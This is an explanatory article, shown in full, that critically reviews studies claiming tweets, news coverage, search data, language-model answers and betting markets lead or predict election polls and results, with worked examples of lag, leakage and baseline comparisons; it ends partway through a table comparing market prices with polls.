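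Tweets did better at following Obama's approval rating in 2009, with a correlation of 0.73, but the rating fell for most of that year, so any other series that fell steadily would have matched it too. Pasek et al. (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President*, later compared tweets about Obama with large surveys and, after adjusting for demographics, found similar long-term trends but very different patterns in the finer detail, which is the only place a lead of a few days can show up.

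### Ten days ahead in 2016

Bovet and colleagues had much more data on voting preferences, with 171 million tweets that named Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, posted by 11 million users between 1 June and election day. They used hashtags such as #ImWithHer and #MAGA to label about a million tweets as favouring one side, and trained a program on those to classify the rest. Each day they assigned each user to the candidate most of that user's tweets favoured. Counting users instead of tweets keeps the most active users from dominating the total.

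They compared Clinton's share of Twitter users with the New York Times average of 270 polls. With the Twitter data averaged over 13 days, the fit was best when Twitter led the polls by ten days, with a correlation of 0.93 and an RMSE of 0.31 percentage points. The error is small partly because the poll average hardly moved. The fitted line has a slope of 0.185, so a ten-point swing on Twitter corresponds to less than two points in the polls.

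A forecaster could not have used all ten days of the lead. An average of the last *w* days describes opinion (*w* − 1)/2 days ago, so

usable lead = total lead − (w − 1)/2

For a 13-day average, the usable lead is 10 − 6, or 4 days. Bovet and colleagues found the same total lead whatever the length of the average, but the signal matched the polls best with a 21-day average. At that length the usable lead is 10 − 10, or zero, so the signal would have given no advance notice of the polls.

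Bovet and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, fitting everything on data from 1 June to 1 September and keeping the fit unchanged until the election. The total lead was 11 days. With a nine-day average, this let them estimate the poll average seven days ahead.

| Estimate of the poll average seven days ahead | RMSE in points |
|---|---|
| Statistical model of the polls' own past (ARIMA) | 0.33 |
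| Twitter | 0.40 |
| Mean of earlier polls | 0.83 |
| Straight line through the last three weeks of polls | 1.19 |

Twitter was much more accurate than the two simple methods, but both were weak baselines. A straight-line forecast assumes that every swing will continue, and in 2016 the swings kept reversing. The comparison leaves out the "no change" baseline. Twitter was less accurate than ARIMA, a standard model that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors.

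Bovet and colleagues answer that ARIMA used new polls every day, while the Twitter estimate used none after 1 September. That is impressive evidence that their measure follows the same movements as the polls. But a forecaster in October also had the new polls and would want to know whether adding Twitter to ARIMA reduces the error below 0.33, which Bovet and colleagues do not report. An earlier version of the paper, by Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016), did not include ARIMA, and its abstract gave the ten-day lead as a main result, which the published abstract no longer mentions.

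### How a poll average creates a lead

Suppose a candidate's support jumps from 46% to 50% on the day of a debate and stays there. An online signal measures each day's opinion on the same day but doesn't predict later changes. One pollster publishes a poll every day, based on three days of interviews that ended three days earlier. Each poll is therefore 4 days old when it is published, counting from the middle day of interviews. A website averages the polls published over the last seven days, which adds another 3 days to the average age of the data.

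apparent lead = 4 + (7 − 1)/2 = 7 days

| Days after the debate | Signal | Poll average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 47.1 |
| 7 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| 11 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The online signal fits the polling average best with a lead of seven days. However, the people interviewed by the pollster on the day of the debate had already changed their minds, so the signal moved before the average but did not detect the change any earlier than the interviews did.

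Many real polling averages respond more slowly than this one. If polls arrive at an even rate, FiftyPlusOne's weights give them an average age of about 26 days early in the campaign and about 6 days in the last two weeks. A signal that only tracks current opinion would therefore seem to lead the average by almost four weeks in the summer and about one week in November.

The same objection applies to the ten-day lead in 2016. Bovet and colleagues measured it from the middle date of the tweets in their average to the day the newspaper's poll average showed the same movement, so they corrected for the age of the tweets but not for the age of the poll interviews. They acknowledge that delays in carrying out and compiling polls contribute to the lead, and suggest that opinion on Twitter may also take time to spread to everyone else. If the newspaper's average was about as slow as the one in the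 example, only three of the ten days would need to be explained by the spread of opinion.

A researcher can separate a lead over public opinion from the delay in polling by using individual polls and dating each one by the middle of its fieldwork. Hendrickx, Arcucci and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation*, which used 97 polls on the Brexit referendum of June 2016. They found that tweets led the polls by 16 days. They attributed two of these days to the time needed for interviews and publication, and concluded that Twitter ran 14 days ahead of public opinion itself.

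The evidence for this lead is weak. The correlation between tweets and polls was −0.03 without a shift and 0.25 with the best shift, at which the tweets accounted for about 6% of the variation in the polls. Hendrickx and colleagues tried only shifts of 0 to 23 days with Twitter ahead, so their method could not have shown that the polls moved first. They were reassured that four versions of the calculation gave 15 or 16 days, but all four used the same tweets and polls. Their smoothing method also used data from after each date, so each smoothed figure included tweets that were not yet available on that date.

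Other studies have found quite different leads. Bovet and colleagues cite work on the 2013 German election in which the best correlation between a party's mentions and its polls was only 0.28, with a shift of one day. If tweets showed public opinion in advance, the delay should not vary so much between countries.

### Does the signal improve a forecast of the next poll?

Comparing forecasts with and without tweets avoids much of the trouble with dates. If the poll average lags, a model that includes its recent values should be able to correct for the lag, so the tweets have to add information beyond that to improve the forecast.

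Nick Beauchamp, a political scientist, tested whether tweets could predict state polls during the 2012 American election. He collected about 120 million political tweets from 24 states, posted between 1 September and election day, and used a program to find which of thousands of words became more common when the polls moved (O'Connell 2016, *Want the most telling presidential polling data?*). The abstract of *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter* (Beauchamp 2014) describes tests that moved forward through the campaign, always predicting polls not yet used to fit the model. It reports that the tweets predicted short-term changes more accurately than past polls alone could. The abstract of the published article, *Predicting and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter Textual Data* (Beauchamp 2016), makes the weaker claim that such measures "track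 and to some degree predict" the polls.

The forecasts O'Connell describes were for the next day's polls, so they gave only one day's lead. They worked best during and just after the presidential debates, when many people were reacting to the same event. That is plausible, since a debate can change opinion overnight and earlier polls can't reflect that change. Beauchamp's method also got the winner right in all but two of the states. But only Indiana and North Carolina changed sides between 2008 and 2012, so assuming the same winners as in 2008 would also have missed at most two states.

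The method may be more useful for filling gaps in polling than for anticipating changes in the polls. Pollsters neglect states where the result is not in doubt, and Beauchamp proposes using tweets to estimate opinion there. In a state with no polls, tweets can be useful even if they don't show changes earlier than polls would.

*Voting Intentions on Social Media and Political Opinion Polls* took a narrower approach and counted only tweets in which people stated how they would vote. The 2021 study started with about 386 million tweets on the 2016 presidential campaign and kept those with a word such as "I" or "we" close to "vote". Programs trained on labelled examples then decided whether each tweet expressed a real intention, whether it was for or against a candidate, and which candidate it meant. This left 48,881 tweets by 41,029 people. The index for Trump is

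(votes for Trump + votes against Clinton) / (all votes for or against either)

where "votes" means stated intentions on that day.

The study then forecast the next day's polls from the previous five days of polls, with and without the index. The machine learning methods it tried were AdaBoost and gradient boosting, which both combine many simple models, and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

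| Model | RMSE, polls only | RMSE, polls and tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the previous day | 1.90 | – |
| AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only gradient boosting, the least accurate of the three models, clearly improved with tweets. Even then, it was less accurate than the other two models were without tweets. The study concludes that voting intentions on Twitter add information to the polls, but a forecaster choosing from this table would use the LSTM without tweets.

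Polls estimated Trump's national support much more accurately than the index in *Voting Intentions on Social Media and Political Opinion Polls*. The index often gave him around 60%, while polls had him just under 50%, and he received about 49% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. The paper treats the index's higher figures as a promising sign because Trump won the election, but he lost the popular vote.

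### Whether news coverage leads or follows the polls

A news-based signal can lead the polls only if coverage changes before support does. Support could just as plausibly change first, since journalists write more about parties that are doing well. In Britain, the BBC and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom defended the attention given to the UK Independence Party (UKIP) by pointing to its growing support.

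Murphy and Devine, in *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*, used Granger's method to test whether media coverage of the party predicted later support for it, and whether support predicted later coverage. They compared the monthly number of newspaper articles naming UKIP, 65,416 in total between January 2004 and April 2017, with the party's support in Ipsos MORI polls, controlling for elections, unemployment and public concern about immigration. More coverage predicted higher support later, but higher support did not predict more coverage. Looking at the history in detail, they also found periods when coverage rose while support was flat or falling, and support rose afterwards.

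Even a month with an exceptionally large increase in coverage of UKIP would later add only about one point to the party's support, according to Gulf Times' *Media coverage of Ukip helped to increase its support*. In the article, Murphy warns against treating coverage as the main cause of the party's rise. One point is within the usual error of a single poll, so the effect would have been of little use to a forecaster.

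Deacon and Wring (2016) came to the opposite conclusion about UKIP. They attribute the growth in coverage mainly to the party's continued success at elections, together with changes in how it and its opponents dealt with the media. Monthly data may partly explain the disagreement. Murphy and Devine used the poll closest to the middle of each month but counted articles for the whole month. If a good poll on the 15th produced two weeks of extra articles, the poll and the articles would fall in the same month, and the test would not show which came first. Their result is therefore better evidence about slow changes over several months than about whether news leads polls by a week.

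Daily data on the 2016 presidential race suggest that news coverage of some topics moved before the polls did. *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis* found that when Fox News gave more coverage to Clinton's emails, her lead over Trump tended to shrink 19 days later. More coverage of the economy by Fox News, CNN or *USA Today* was followed by an increase in her lead 11 to 16 days later. These delays are long for news, and may partly reflect polls being slow to register changes in opinion. The study also tested several topics, outlets and delays at the 1% significance level, at which about one in every hundred combinations with no real relationship would still pass.

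Before party nominations, voters know less about the candidates, so coverage might matter more. *Road to the White House* (2020) examined American presidential primaries, but compared news with Twitter, not polls. Over periods of up to 24 hours, each helped to predict the other, and news was the stronger predictor. If Twitter users are partly reacting to the news, the two signals are not independent evidence that opinion has moved. Both may move before the polls only because journalists and Twitter users respond to an event within hours, while pollsters need days to measure its effect.

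### Why a perfect forecast of the next poll can still be wrong

A forecast of the polls contains two possible errors when someone uses it to predict an election:

signal − vote = (signal − later poll) + (later poll − vote)

Lead-lag studies are meant to reduce the error in predicting the final polls. Even a signal that predicted those polls perfectly would still miss the result by as much as the polls did. FiveThirtyEight's final average in 2024 had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, so a signal that had predicted it ten days early would have put the wrong candidate in front.

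Fitting the signal to polls builds their errors into it. If every poll overstates a candidate by three points, the constant *b* rises to match. The Twitter figures from 2016 show how much of a signal's apparent accuracy can come from this step. Between June and the election, an average of 55% of each day's users favoured Clinton and 40% favoured Trump, which gives Clinton 58% of those who took a side. The fitted line turns this into

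0.185 × 58 + 41.5 = 52.2%

Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote. The raw Twitter figure was about seven points too high, and nearly all of the correction came from the polls. In the Brexit data, 63% of the tweets that took a side supported Remain, but Leave won.

To correct the polls with an online signal, a researcher would have to fit the signal to election results, but each campaign provides only one national result. Gayo-Avello (2013) writes that O'Connor and colleagues correlated tweets with opinion polls, whereas Tumasjan and colleagues claimed to predict an election.

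Tweets might still show when the polls are going wrong. Bovet and colleagues noticed that Clinton's share on Twitter rose and fell mostly with how many of her own supporters were posting. When the FBI reopened the question of her emails on 28 October, Trump's share rose because Clinton's supporters went quiet, not because Trump's became more active. Since the polls moved in the same way, Bovet and colleagues suggest that pollsters may have been missing some of Trump's supporters too. This resembles Gelman's argument that many swings in the polls reflect who is willing to answer. But Bovet and colleagues identified this warning sign after the election, and they did not estimate how far off the polls would be.

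## Text-based forecasts published before the vote

Most successful predictions from online signals come from retrospective tests, in which the analyst can choose which words, parties and days to count after seeing the result. Publishing a forecast before the vote prevents this, so a success is less likely to be luck.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers test 100 signals. Ten are useful and come close to the election result 80% of the time, while 90 are worthless and come close 20% of the time. In a forward test, where each forecast is made before the vote, 8 useful signals and 18 worthless ones succeed, so a successful signal has a 31% chance of being useful. In a retrospective test, each researcher tries ten versions of a signal and reports the best. If the versions are independent, 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the worthless signals succeed. About 80 worthless signals then succeed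 along with the ten useful ones, so a successful signal has only an 11% chance of being useful, compared with 10% before the test. One forward success is still weak evidence, but a second would raise the chance from 31% to 64%.

Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello (2011), in *How Not To Predict Elections*, tested published Twitter methods on US Senate races, found that they did no better than chance, and proposed standards for a valid prediction. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, sums up the requirements by saying that forecasters should publish the prediction before the vote, explain how the algorithm works, and compare the prediction with a reasonable baseline, which is "almost certainly not random chance".

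### Daily forecasts for Congress in 2012

Huberty followed these standards when forecasting the 2012 US House elections. He released his code beforehand and published new forecasts daily, using tweets collected from 12 September, 55 days before the vote.

Huberty trained the model on the 2010 election. For each race, he counted pairs of neighbouring words in tweets that named a candidate, after replacing the names with party labels. He then used a combination of machine learning methods to find which pairs were associated with a Democratic victory. He tested the model on 2010 races held out of the training data, then used it to forecast 2012. The table shows how often it predicted the winner.

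| Seats | Races | Twitter model | Always picking the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Democratic | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, Republican | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, Democratic | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, Republican | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| 2012, no incumbent | 21 | 67% | – |

The model's accuracy in Democratic seats hardly changed between 2010 and 2012, although Huberty writes that its success "collapses" in 2012. The accuracy of the baseline, which always picks the incumbent, changed much more. It was easy to beat in 2010, when many Democrats lost, and hard to beat in 2012. Across the 348 seats that had an incumbent in 2012, the model correctly predicted about 305 winners and the baseline about 315.

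The test on held-out races was fair by the usual standards of machine learning, but it was misleading because it showed only that the model could predict other races in the same election, with the same issues and national mood. Some of the most influential word pairs identified the incumbent, such as "congressman" followed by a candidate's name. Others concerned issues such as health care reform, and their relationship to the vote did not carry over to 2012.

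A programming error spoiled the forward test's forecasts for the last several days. Huberty corrected it later, so the accuracy he reports for those days is for the corrected forecasts, not the published ones.

Huberty also tested two simpler methods, counting tweets and scoring their tone, by fitting them to 2010 and applying them to 2012. He did this after the vote, but the models could not learn from the 2012 results. With shares of the vote in percent and the share of tweets between 0 and 1, the first model was

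Republican vote = 22.0 + 5.4 × Republican share of tweets + 0.62 × previous Republican vote

A candidate whose share of tweets rose from 40% to 60% would gain only 1.1 points. The effect was statistically significant, but adding tweets to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 70% to 71%. In races decided by ten points or less, the model correctly predicted 63% of the winners in 2010 and 53% in 2012, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

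A Twitter forecast that does no better than naming the incumbent has no useful lead time, because anyone can name the incumbent two years before the vote. *Can we vote with our tweet?* (Huberty, 2015) examined forecasts for the United States, Germany and other democracies and concluded that every known method based on social media had failed when used to predict a future election.

### Search data and polls in Scotland

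A Scottish team had more success by combining online data with polls. In MacDonald and Mao (2016), in *Forecasting the 2015 General Election with Internet Big Data*, the method has four steps:

1. Use a program to find the main topics in newspaper articles about each party, such as tax or the 2014 independence referendum.
2. Measure public interest in each topic through Google searches, tweets and Wikipedia page views.
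3. Fit a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each party's poll share from the recent poll shares of all the parties and from interest in each topic.
4. Drop the topics that make no significant difference, and project the vote.

Tweets made no lasting difference in any version, so the forecasts use polls, searches and, later, page views. The BBC programme *Scotland 2015* reported two of these forecasts before the general election of 7 May 2015, the first using data up to 26 March and the second using data up to 1 May. The table gives vote shares in percent, followed by the predicted range of seats.

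| Party | Shown 28 April, 9 days before | Shown 6 May, 1 day before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 43.8 / 50–56 | 48.8 / 51–57 | 50.0 / 56 |
| Labour | 32.1 / 3–9 | 24.0 / 0–6 | 24.3 / 1 |
| Conservatives | 14.7 / 0–1 | 16.7 / 0–1 | 14.9 / 1 |
| Liberal Democrats | 4.9 / 0–1 | 6.2 / 0–1 | 7.5 / 1 |
| MAE of shares | 4.2 | 1.1 | – |

The second forecast was very accurate, with an error of 1.1 points. The first correctly predicted the SNP's landslide in seats but predicted votes poorly, with an error of 4.2 points and three of the four results outside its 95% ranges. If the second error is counted as good and the first as bad, the method's lead time was somewhere between 6 and 42 days measured from the date of the data, or between 1 and 9 days measured from the date of the broadcast.

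Polls had already shown the landslide. A month before the vote, New Statesman (2015) reported that the poll-based model on its election site gave the SNP 55 seats and had forecast 55 or 56 since February. Without Lord Ashcroft's polls of individual constituencies, the model would have given the party 48 or 49.

It is unclear what the searches added, because MacDonald and Mao do not show what the same equations would have predicted from polls alone. In the model behind the first forecast, the largest effect outside the polls was a permanent shift after the independence referendum, rather than an online signal. This shift added 4.1 points for the SNP and subtracted 2.2 for Labour.

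For the whole of Britain, the programme reported a forecast on 6 May of 285 Conservative seats, with a range of 263 to 310. The party won 330. A final version, with data up to 5 May, gave them 318 seats and a range of 306 to 330. MacDonald and Mao describe all three forecasts as real-time, but say that the BBC reported only the first two. A year later, The Sunday Post wrote that they had run the model on the weekend before the election and predicted 318 seats, but that weekend's forecast was 285.

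The final version also used a slightly different analysis, which added "SNP" to the Conservatives' news topics for every week of the campaign. The change may be justified, since the Conservatives were warning about a Labour government dependent on the SNP. But without a copy published before the vote, nobody can check when it was made. The seat figure was also more accurate than the vote shares it was based on, which put the Conservatives 3.7 points ahead. They won by 6.5 points.

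The Sunday Post asked the team to forecast the Scottish Parliament election of 5 May 2016 and published the forecast four days before the vote. The forecast gave the SNP 51.9% of the constituency vote (it won 46.5%), Labour 19.2% (22.6%), the Conservatives 18.0% (22.0%) and the Liberal Democrats 6.4% (7.8%). Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for a Panelbase poll with fieldwork up to 28 April. The forecast also gave the SNP 70 seats and a second majority, but the party won 63 and lost its majority.

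The stated uncertainty was far too small. The SNP's range ran from 51.2% to 52.6%, which is narrower than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. The team had also given a very narrow range in 2014. Using data up to five days before the independence referendum, it forecast 45.0% for "Yes", with a 90% range of 44.8% to 45.2%. "Yes" won 44.7%, so the forecast missed by only 0.3 points, but the result was still just outside the range.

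Forecasts based on Twitter did much worse in the same campaigns. According to MacDonald and Mao, a Canadian company working for the SNP predicted that independence would win by eight points, but it lost by more than ten. In 2015, a forecast by Pete Burnap and other researchers gave the SNP nine seats and made Labour the largest party in Britain.

### Brexit and the American election of 2016

*Predicting Brexit* (Celli, Stepanov and colleagues, 2016) cites Burnap's failed forecast as one that matched the 2015 result "with high accuracy". The paper's own forecast, for the referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union, was accurate. It was posted online the day before the vote and gave Leave 51.79%, compared with a result of 51.9%. Among polls that finished the day it was posted, Populus had Leave on 45%, YouGov had it on 49%, and Opinium had it one point ahead, with 11% undecided.

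The forecast used posts from 20 and 21 June. Each post was first assigned to Leave or Remain using lists of keywords and hashtags, and this count alone gave Leave 61%. A program then classified whether the writer agreed with that side. Posts that agreed with Leave or disagreed with Remain counted as votes for Leave.

A program that could not read the posts at all might have produced the same forecast. Suppose it marks a proportion *q* of posts as agreement, whatever their content. Then

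Leave share = 0.61 × q + 0.39 × (1 − q)

If *q* is 58%, Leave gets 51.8%. If the program classifies at random, *q* is 50% and Leave gets 50%, which would still have been closer to the result than both Populus and YouGov. Classification errors push this kind of forecast towards an even split, which was close to the actual vote.

There are reasons to expect such mistakes. Celli and colleagues had trained and tested the program on roughly 2,000 Italian comments about news articles, and it relied on features such as punctuation and emoticons. They collected posts in 20 languages from 14 countries, and most people in those countries had no vote. These problems don't prove that the program was guessing, but a lopsided election would test it much better. Celli and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from a single event and need further study.

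Andrea Ceron, Luigi Curini and Stefano Iacus combined Twitter data with polls to forecast the 2016 American presidential election, and described the results on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. From 19 September to 2 October, they fitted two Twitter measures to the RealClearPolitics national poll average. The measures were the percentage of negative comments about Donald Trump and the number of people who said they would vote for Hillary Clinton. From 3 October, 36 days before the vote, they kept the fit fixed and used new tweets to estimate the result each day.

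On the eve of the 2016 election, the Twitter estimate put Clinton 1.2 points ahead in the national vote. She won it by 2.1 points, and the last RealClearPolitics average had her about three points ahead, so the Twitter estimate and the polls were about equally close. The Twitter estimate also gave her a 59% chance of becoming president. Because she lost, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.35 (lower is better), which is poor but much better than the New York Times forecast's 0.72.

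The estimate was less useful earlier in the campaign. It showed Trump overtaking Clinton in early October and again on 28 October, when the FBI reopened its investigation into her emails. It consistently showed a narrow lead for Clinton only in the final week, so it predicted the winner of the popular vote about a week ahead. Among the states that decided the presidency, it put Clinton half a point ahead in Michigan, which was closer to the result than the polls were, but it missed Trump's rise in Wisconsin.

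The two measures accounted for 97% of the trend in the polls during the fitting period, but that is less impressive than it sounds because the period lasted only 14 days and a poll average changes little from one day to the next. The three researchers published their article after the election, and they write that their analysis "would have predicted" these figures. They fixed the fit early, which rules out some hindsight, but the article does not show that the forecast was public before the vote.

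### Filteris and the French election of 2017

During the 2017 French presidential election, companies published estimates of each candidate's "digital weight" based on social network activity. France's polling commission, the Commission des sondages, wrote afterwards that studies by Filteris, the most prominent of these companies, had a considerable place in public debate.

The best-documented forecast of this kind came from a Russian company, Brand Analytics. On 29 March, 25 days before the first round, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the company's analysis under a headline saying that the conservative François Fillon was leading the polls again, according to Cyprus Mail's *French polling watchdog warns over Russian news agency’s election report* (2017). The polls had placed him third since mid-February. The table gives the four main candidates' shares in an Ifop (2017) poll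 from two days after Sputnik's report and an Ipsos (2017) poll from the last week before the vote.

| | Macron | Le Pen | Fillon | Mélenchon | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ifop, 31 March, 23 days before | 26 | 25 | 17.5 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Ipsos, 16–17 April, 6 days before | 23 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Result, 23 April | 24.0 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.6 | – |

Fillon finished third, as the polls had indicated, and missed the run-off. But a forecast that he would reach it was defensible. On the eve of the vote, the polling blog Ah les sondages (2017) combined all the polls since 8 April and found that the margins of error for Fillon and Marine Le Pen overlapped slightly, so he could have come second.

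Fillon's support was also especially hard to estimate with any method that measures attention, because a scandal over payments to his family kept him in the news. Echobox, a company that tracked interest in the candidates on news websites, admitted that it had "clearly overestimated" his support for this reason.

The commission responded to the Sputnik report by warning publicly that the study was not representative and that Sputnik had wrongly called it a poll. French law defines a poll as a survey that questions a sample of people, so counting posts does not qualify. The commission therefore had no power to check Filteris's methods, which the company had not disclosed to it, and it asked the authorities to consider the problem.

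The commission also noted the paradox that the online studies, which claimed to predict the vote, were generally much further from the result than the polls, which pollsters say are not predictions. This evidence is useful because it covers a whole group of forecasters, not just the most successful. But the commission names Filteris without giving any of its forecasts, so readers can't calculate that company's error or lead time from the commission's judgement.

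### Asking language models

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text. A forecaster could therefore ask one for a prediction instead of choosing keywords and counting posts. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and varied their wording to make more than 12,000.

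Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues worked out what their other answers implied. They asked how all voters, and the supporters of each candidate, would answer questions in an exit poll. In a simplified version with two candidates, let *a* be the percentage of all voters who agree with some statement, *h* the percentage of Kamala Harris's voters and *t* the percentage of Trump's. If *w* is Harris's share of the vote,

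a = w × h + (1 − w) × t

w = (a − t) / (h − t)

Suppose a model estimates that the economy is good in the view of 50% of all voters, 80% of Harris voters and 30% of Trump voters. These estimates imply that Harris will win 40% of the vote. If its estimates for a question on abortion are then 52% of all voters, 90% of Harris voters and 10% of Trump voters, they imply that she will win 52.5%.

Cen and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in the real answers, which pointed to a Harris victory on some questions and a Trump victory on others. Small errors also have a large effect on the calculation when the two groups of voters hold similar views. If *h* and *t* are 20 points apart, an error of two points in *a* changes the implied vote share by ten points. The contradictions are therefore good evidence that these answers could not serve as a forecast, but weaker evidence about how well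 a model could predict the result if it gave a direct forecast.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used the same data for an easier task. It compared the models' estimates of the share of voters with a favourable opinion of each candidate with five polls taken between July and October. All nine models that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave well over 80%. Errors for Trump were usually 5 to 10 points, in both directions.

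Giving the models web search did not reliably reduce their errors, although current polls were easy to find online. Many models also repeated the same figure for days, and GPT-4o never changed its estimate for Trump, so during those periods the estimates could not show a change in opinion before the polls did.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained much more text about Trump, since Harris became the candidate only shortly before the study. They also note that they asked simple questions and did not try to get the best possible forecast. They cite a 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues that searches for relevant news, makes several forecasts and combines them, with results close to those of human forecasters on general events. All the models in the 2024 data are now more than two years old, so their errors are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

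### When the training data contain the result

A newer model's training data probably include the result of the 2024 election, a problem researchers call leakage. If the model predicts a Trump victory from articles dated October 2024, its answer may reflect that data rather than the articles, so the test would not reliably show whether it can forecast an election.

Leakage is especially damaging to measurements of lead time. Suppose a model remembers the winners of 80% of past elections and has to forecast the rest. With *a* for its true accuracy at a given distance from the vote,

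measured accuracy = 0.80 + 0.20 × a

If a model's true accuracy is 55% at 200 days before the vote and 90% on the last day, a test affected by leakage could show 91% and 98%. The model would then appear to predict the result reliably more than six months ahead. Accuracy that hardly falls as the forecast date moves back is therefore a warning sign of leakage, but not proof, since some elections are easy to predict early.

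Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check whether it has done so. Removing the names may not help either, since the model could identify the 2016 election from a mention of a candidate's emails. A web search can also reveal the result if it returns a page that has an old date but was updated after the vote. Even a model that only scores the tone of old articles might give a campaign lower scores if its training data included the candidate's loss.

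A sound test needs a vote held after the model's training data end. The study by Cen and colleagues meets this condition, since all 12 of its models were released before July 2024. Researchers also need to save the answers when the models give them. Cen and colleagues found both gradual and sudden changes in the models' answers, some without any announced update, so a model with the same name may give a different forecast a year later.

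Even without leakage, a model's correct forecast may come mostly from polls it has seen. For example, suppose researchers ask ten chatbots which party will win a vote two weeks away. All ten name the right party when given polls and betting odds, but six name the wrong one without them.

The ten chatbots were given the same figures, so their unanimous answers are not independent forecasts and may only repeat what the polls and markets already showed. The answers without polls are a better test of what the models could add, and most of those answers are wrong in this example.

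## Betting markets compared with polls as the vote approaches

A betting price, like a chatbot's forecast, may mostly reflect the polls. But traders, unlike chatbots, lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to correct for polling errors where they can.

### From a price to a probability

Most election contracts are winner-take-all, which means that they pay one dollar if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of a win, the contract is worth on average

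p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0 = p dollars

A trader who thinks a candidate has a 50% chance should buy at 40 cents and sell at 60. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until the money on the two sides balances. Reading the price as a probability assumes that traders mainly want to profit, and that the well-informed ones have enough money to outweigh the rest.

A vote-share contract pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote. If the candidate wins 44%, it pays 44 cents, so its price is a forecast of that share and can be compared directly with a poll.

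Betting prices respond to news within minutes because the first person to trade on it gets the best price. Jared Dean Katz, who has studied bets on American interest rates, told Fortune (2026) that prices on the betting exchange Kalshi "react instantly to news", whereas the usual survey of banks comes out every six weeks. A new poll is news too, so prices can reflect it almost as soon as the pollster publishes it.

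Betting markets can react quickly to news and still be wrong. During a televised debate in October 2022, the price of Mehmet Oz, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Pennsylvania, rose to 65% within moments of his opponent John Fetterman starting to speak. It stayed near that level for the next week, but Fetterman won. Gelman's *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi calling the reaction "absurd". In 2026, by contrast, traders seem to have ignored invented polls that several news organisations reported as real. Kalshi told NPR that its prices "barely reacted at all", according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*.

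### The Iowa market against raw polls

The University of Iowa opened the first modern election market in 1988. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), Berg, Nelson and Rietz, all directors of the market, compared its vote-share prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They paired each poll with the market's closing price on the poll's last day of interviews, before traders could have seen the poll, and checked which was closer to the final vote split between the two main parties.

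The market price was closer to the election result than the polls 74% of the time, with an average error of 1.82 points against 3.37 for the polls. The gap was widest far from the vote. More than 100 days ahead, the market's average error was 2.65 points and the polls' was 4.49. In the last five days, the errors were 1.11 and 1.62. The market was closer most often (84% of the time) between 66 and 100 days before the vote, when most of the party conventions took place. A party usually rises in the polls during its convention and then falls back, but market prices did not follow this pattern.

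A market price reflects many polls, which gives it an advantage over any single one. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using an average of the last five polls, and the market was still more accurate 71% of the time. But in 2004, the election with the most polls to average, the poll average usually did better in the final month. The market was more accurate only 42% of the time between 6 and 31 days before the vote and 40% of the time in the last five days.

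The comparison's main weakness is that it uses polls exactly as published. Berg and colleagues give sensible reasons for this. Newspapers report raw polls, forecasters disagree about how to adjust them, and many other things people bet on lack the long record of surveys needed to work out an adjustment. But American presidential elections do have such a record, so forecasters can use it to adjust a poll from May.

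### Turning polls into forecasts

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept the Iowa figures but object that prices are forecasts and raw polls are not. They convert each poll into a forecast before comparing it with the market:

forecast vote = 50 + α + β × (poll share − 50)

The shares are the presidential party's percentages of the two-party vote. This is the fitted line of the timeline method, where *β* is the proportion of a lead that lasts until the vote. The constant *α* corrects for early polls, which tend to understate that party's support. Erikson and Wlezien fit the line using only earlier elections. In their equations for 2004, *β* is below 0.4 at 200 days before the vote and about 0.8 at the end of the campaign.

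Suppose that the president leads by 60% to 40% in a poll in May, while the market price implies 55%. With a *β* of 0.4, and ignoring *α* to keep the example simple, the forecast is

50 + 0.4 × (60 − 50) = 54%

The market is closer to the result than the raw poll if the president wins less than 57.5% of the vote, which is very likely because early leads fade. It is closer than the converted poll only if the president wins more than 54.5%.

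The forecast also gives a probability of winning. If forecasts made in May typically miss by 5 points (one standard deviation), 54% is 0.8 standard deviations above a tie, and the president's chance of winning is 79%, assuming a normal distribution. In the last days of the campaign, the same poll would imply 58% of the vote, and with a typical miss of 2.5 points, the president would be almost certain to win.

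The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in points over the last 200 days of each campaign, or the last 159 in 1988. Erikson and Wlezien match polls and prices by publication date, which they assume was two days after each poll's last interviews.

| Election | Market price | Raw polls | Converted polls |
|---|---|---|---|
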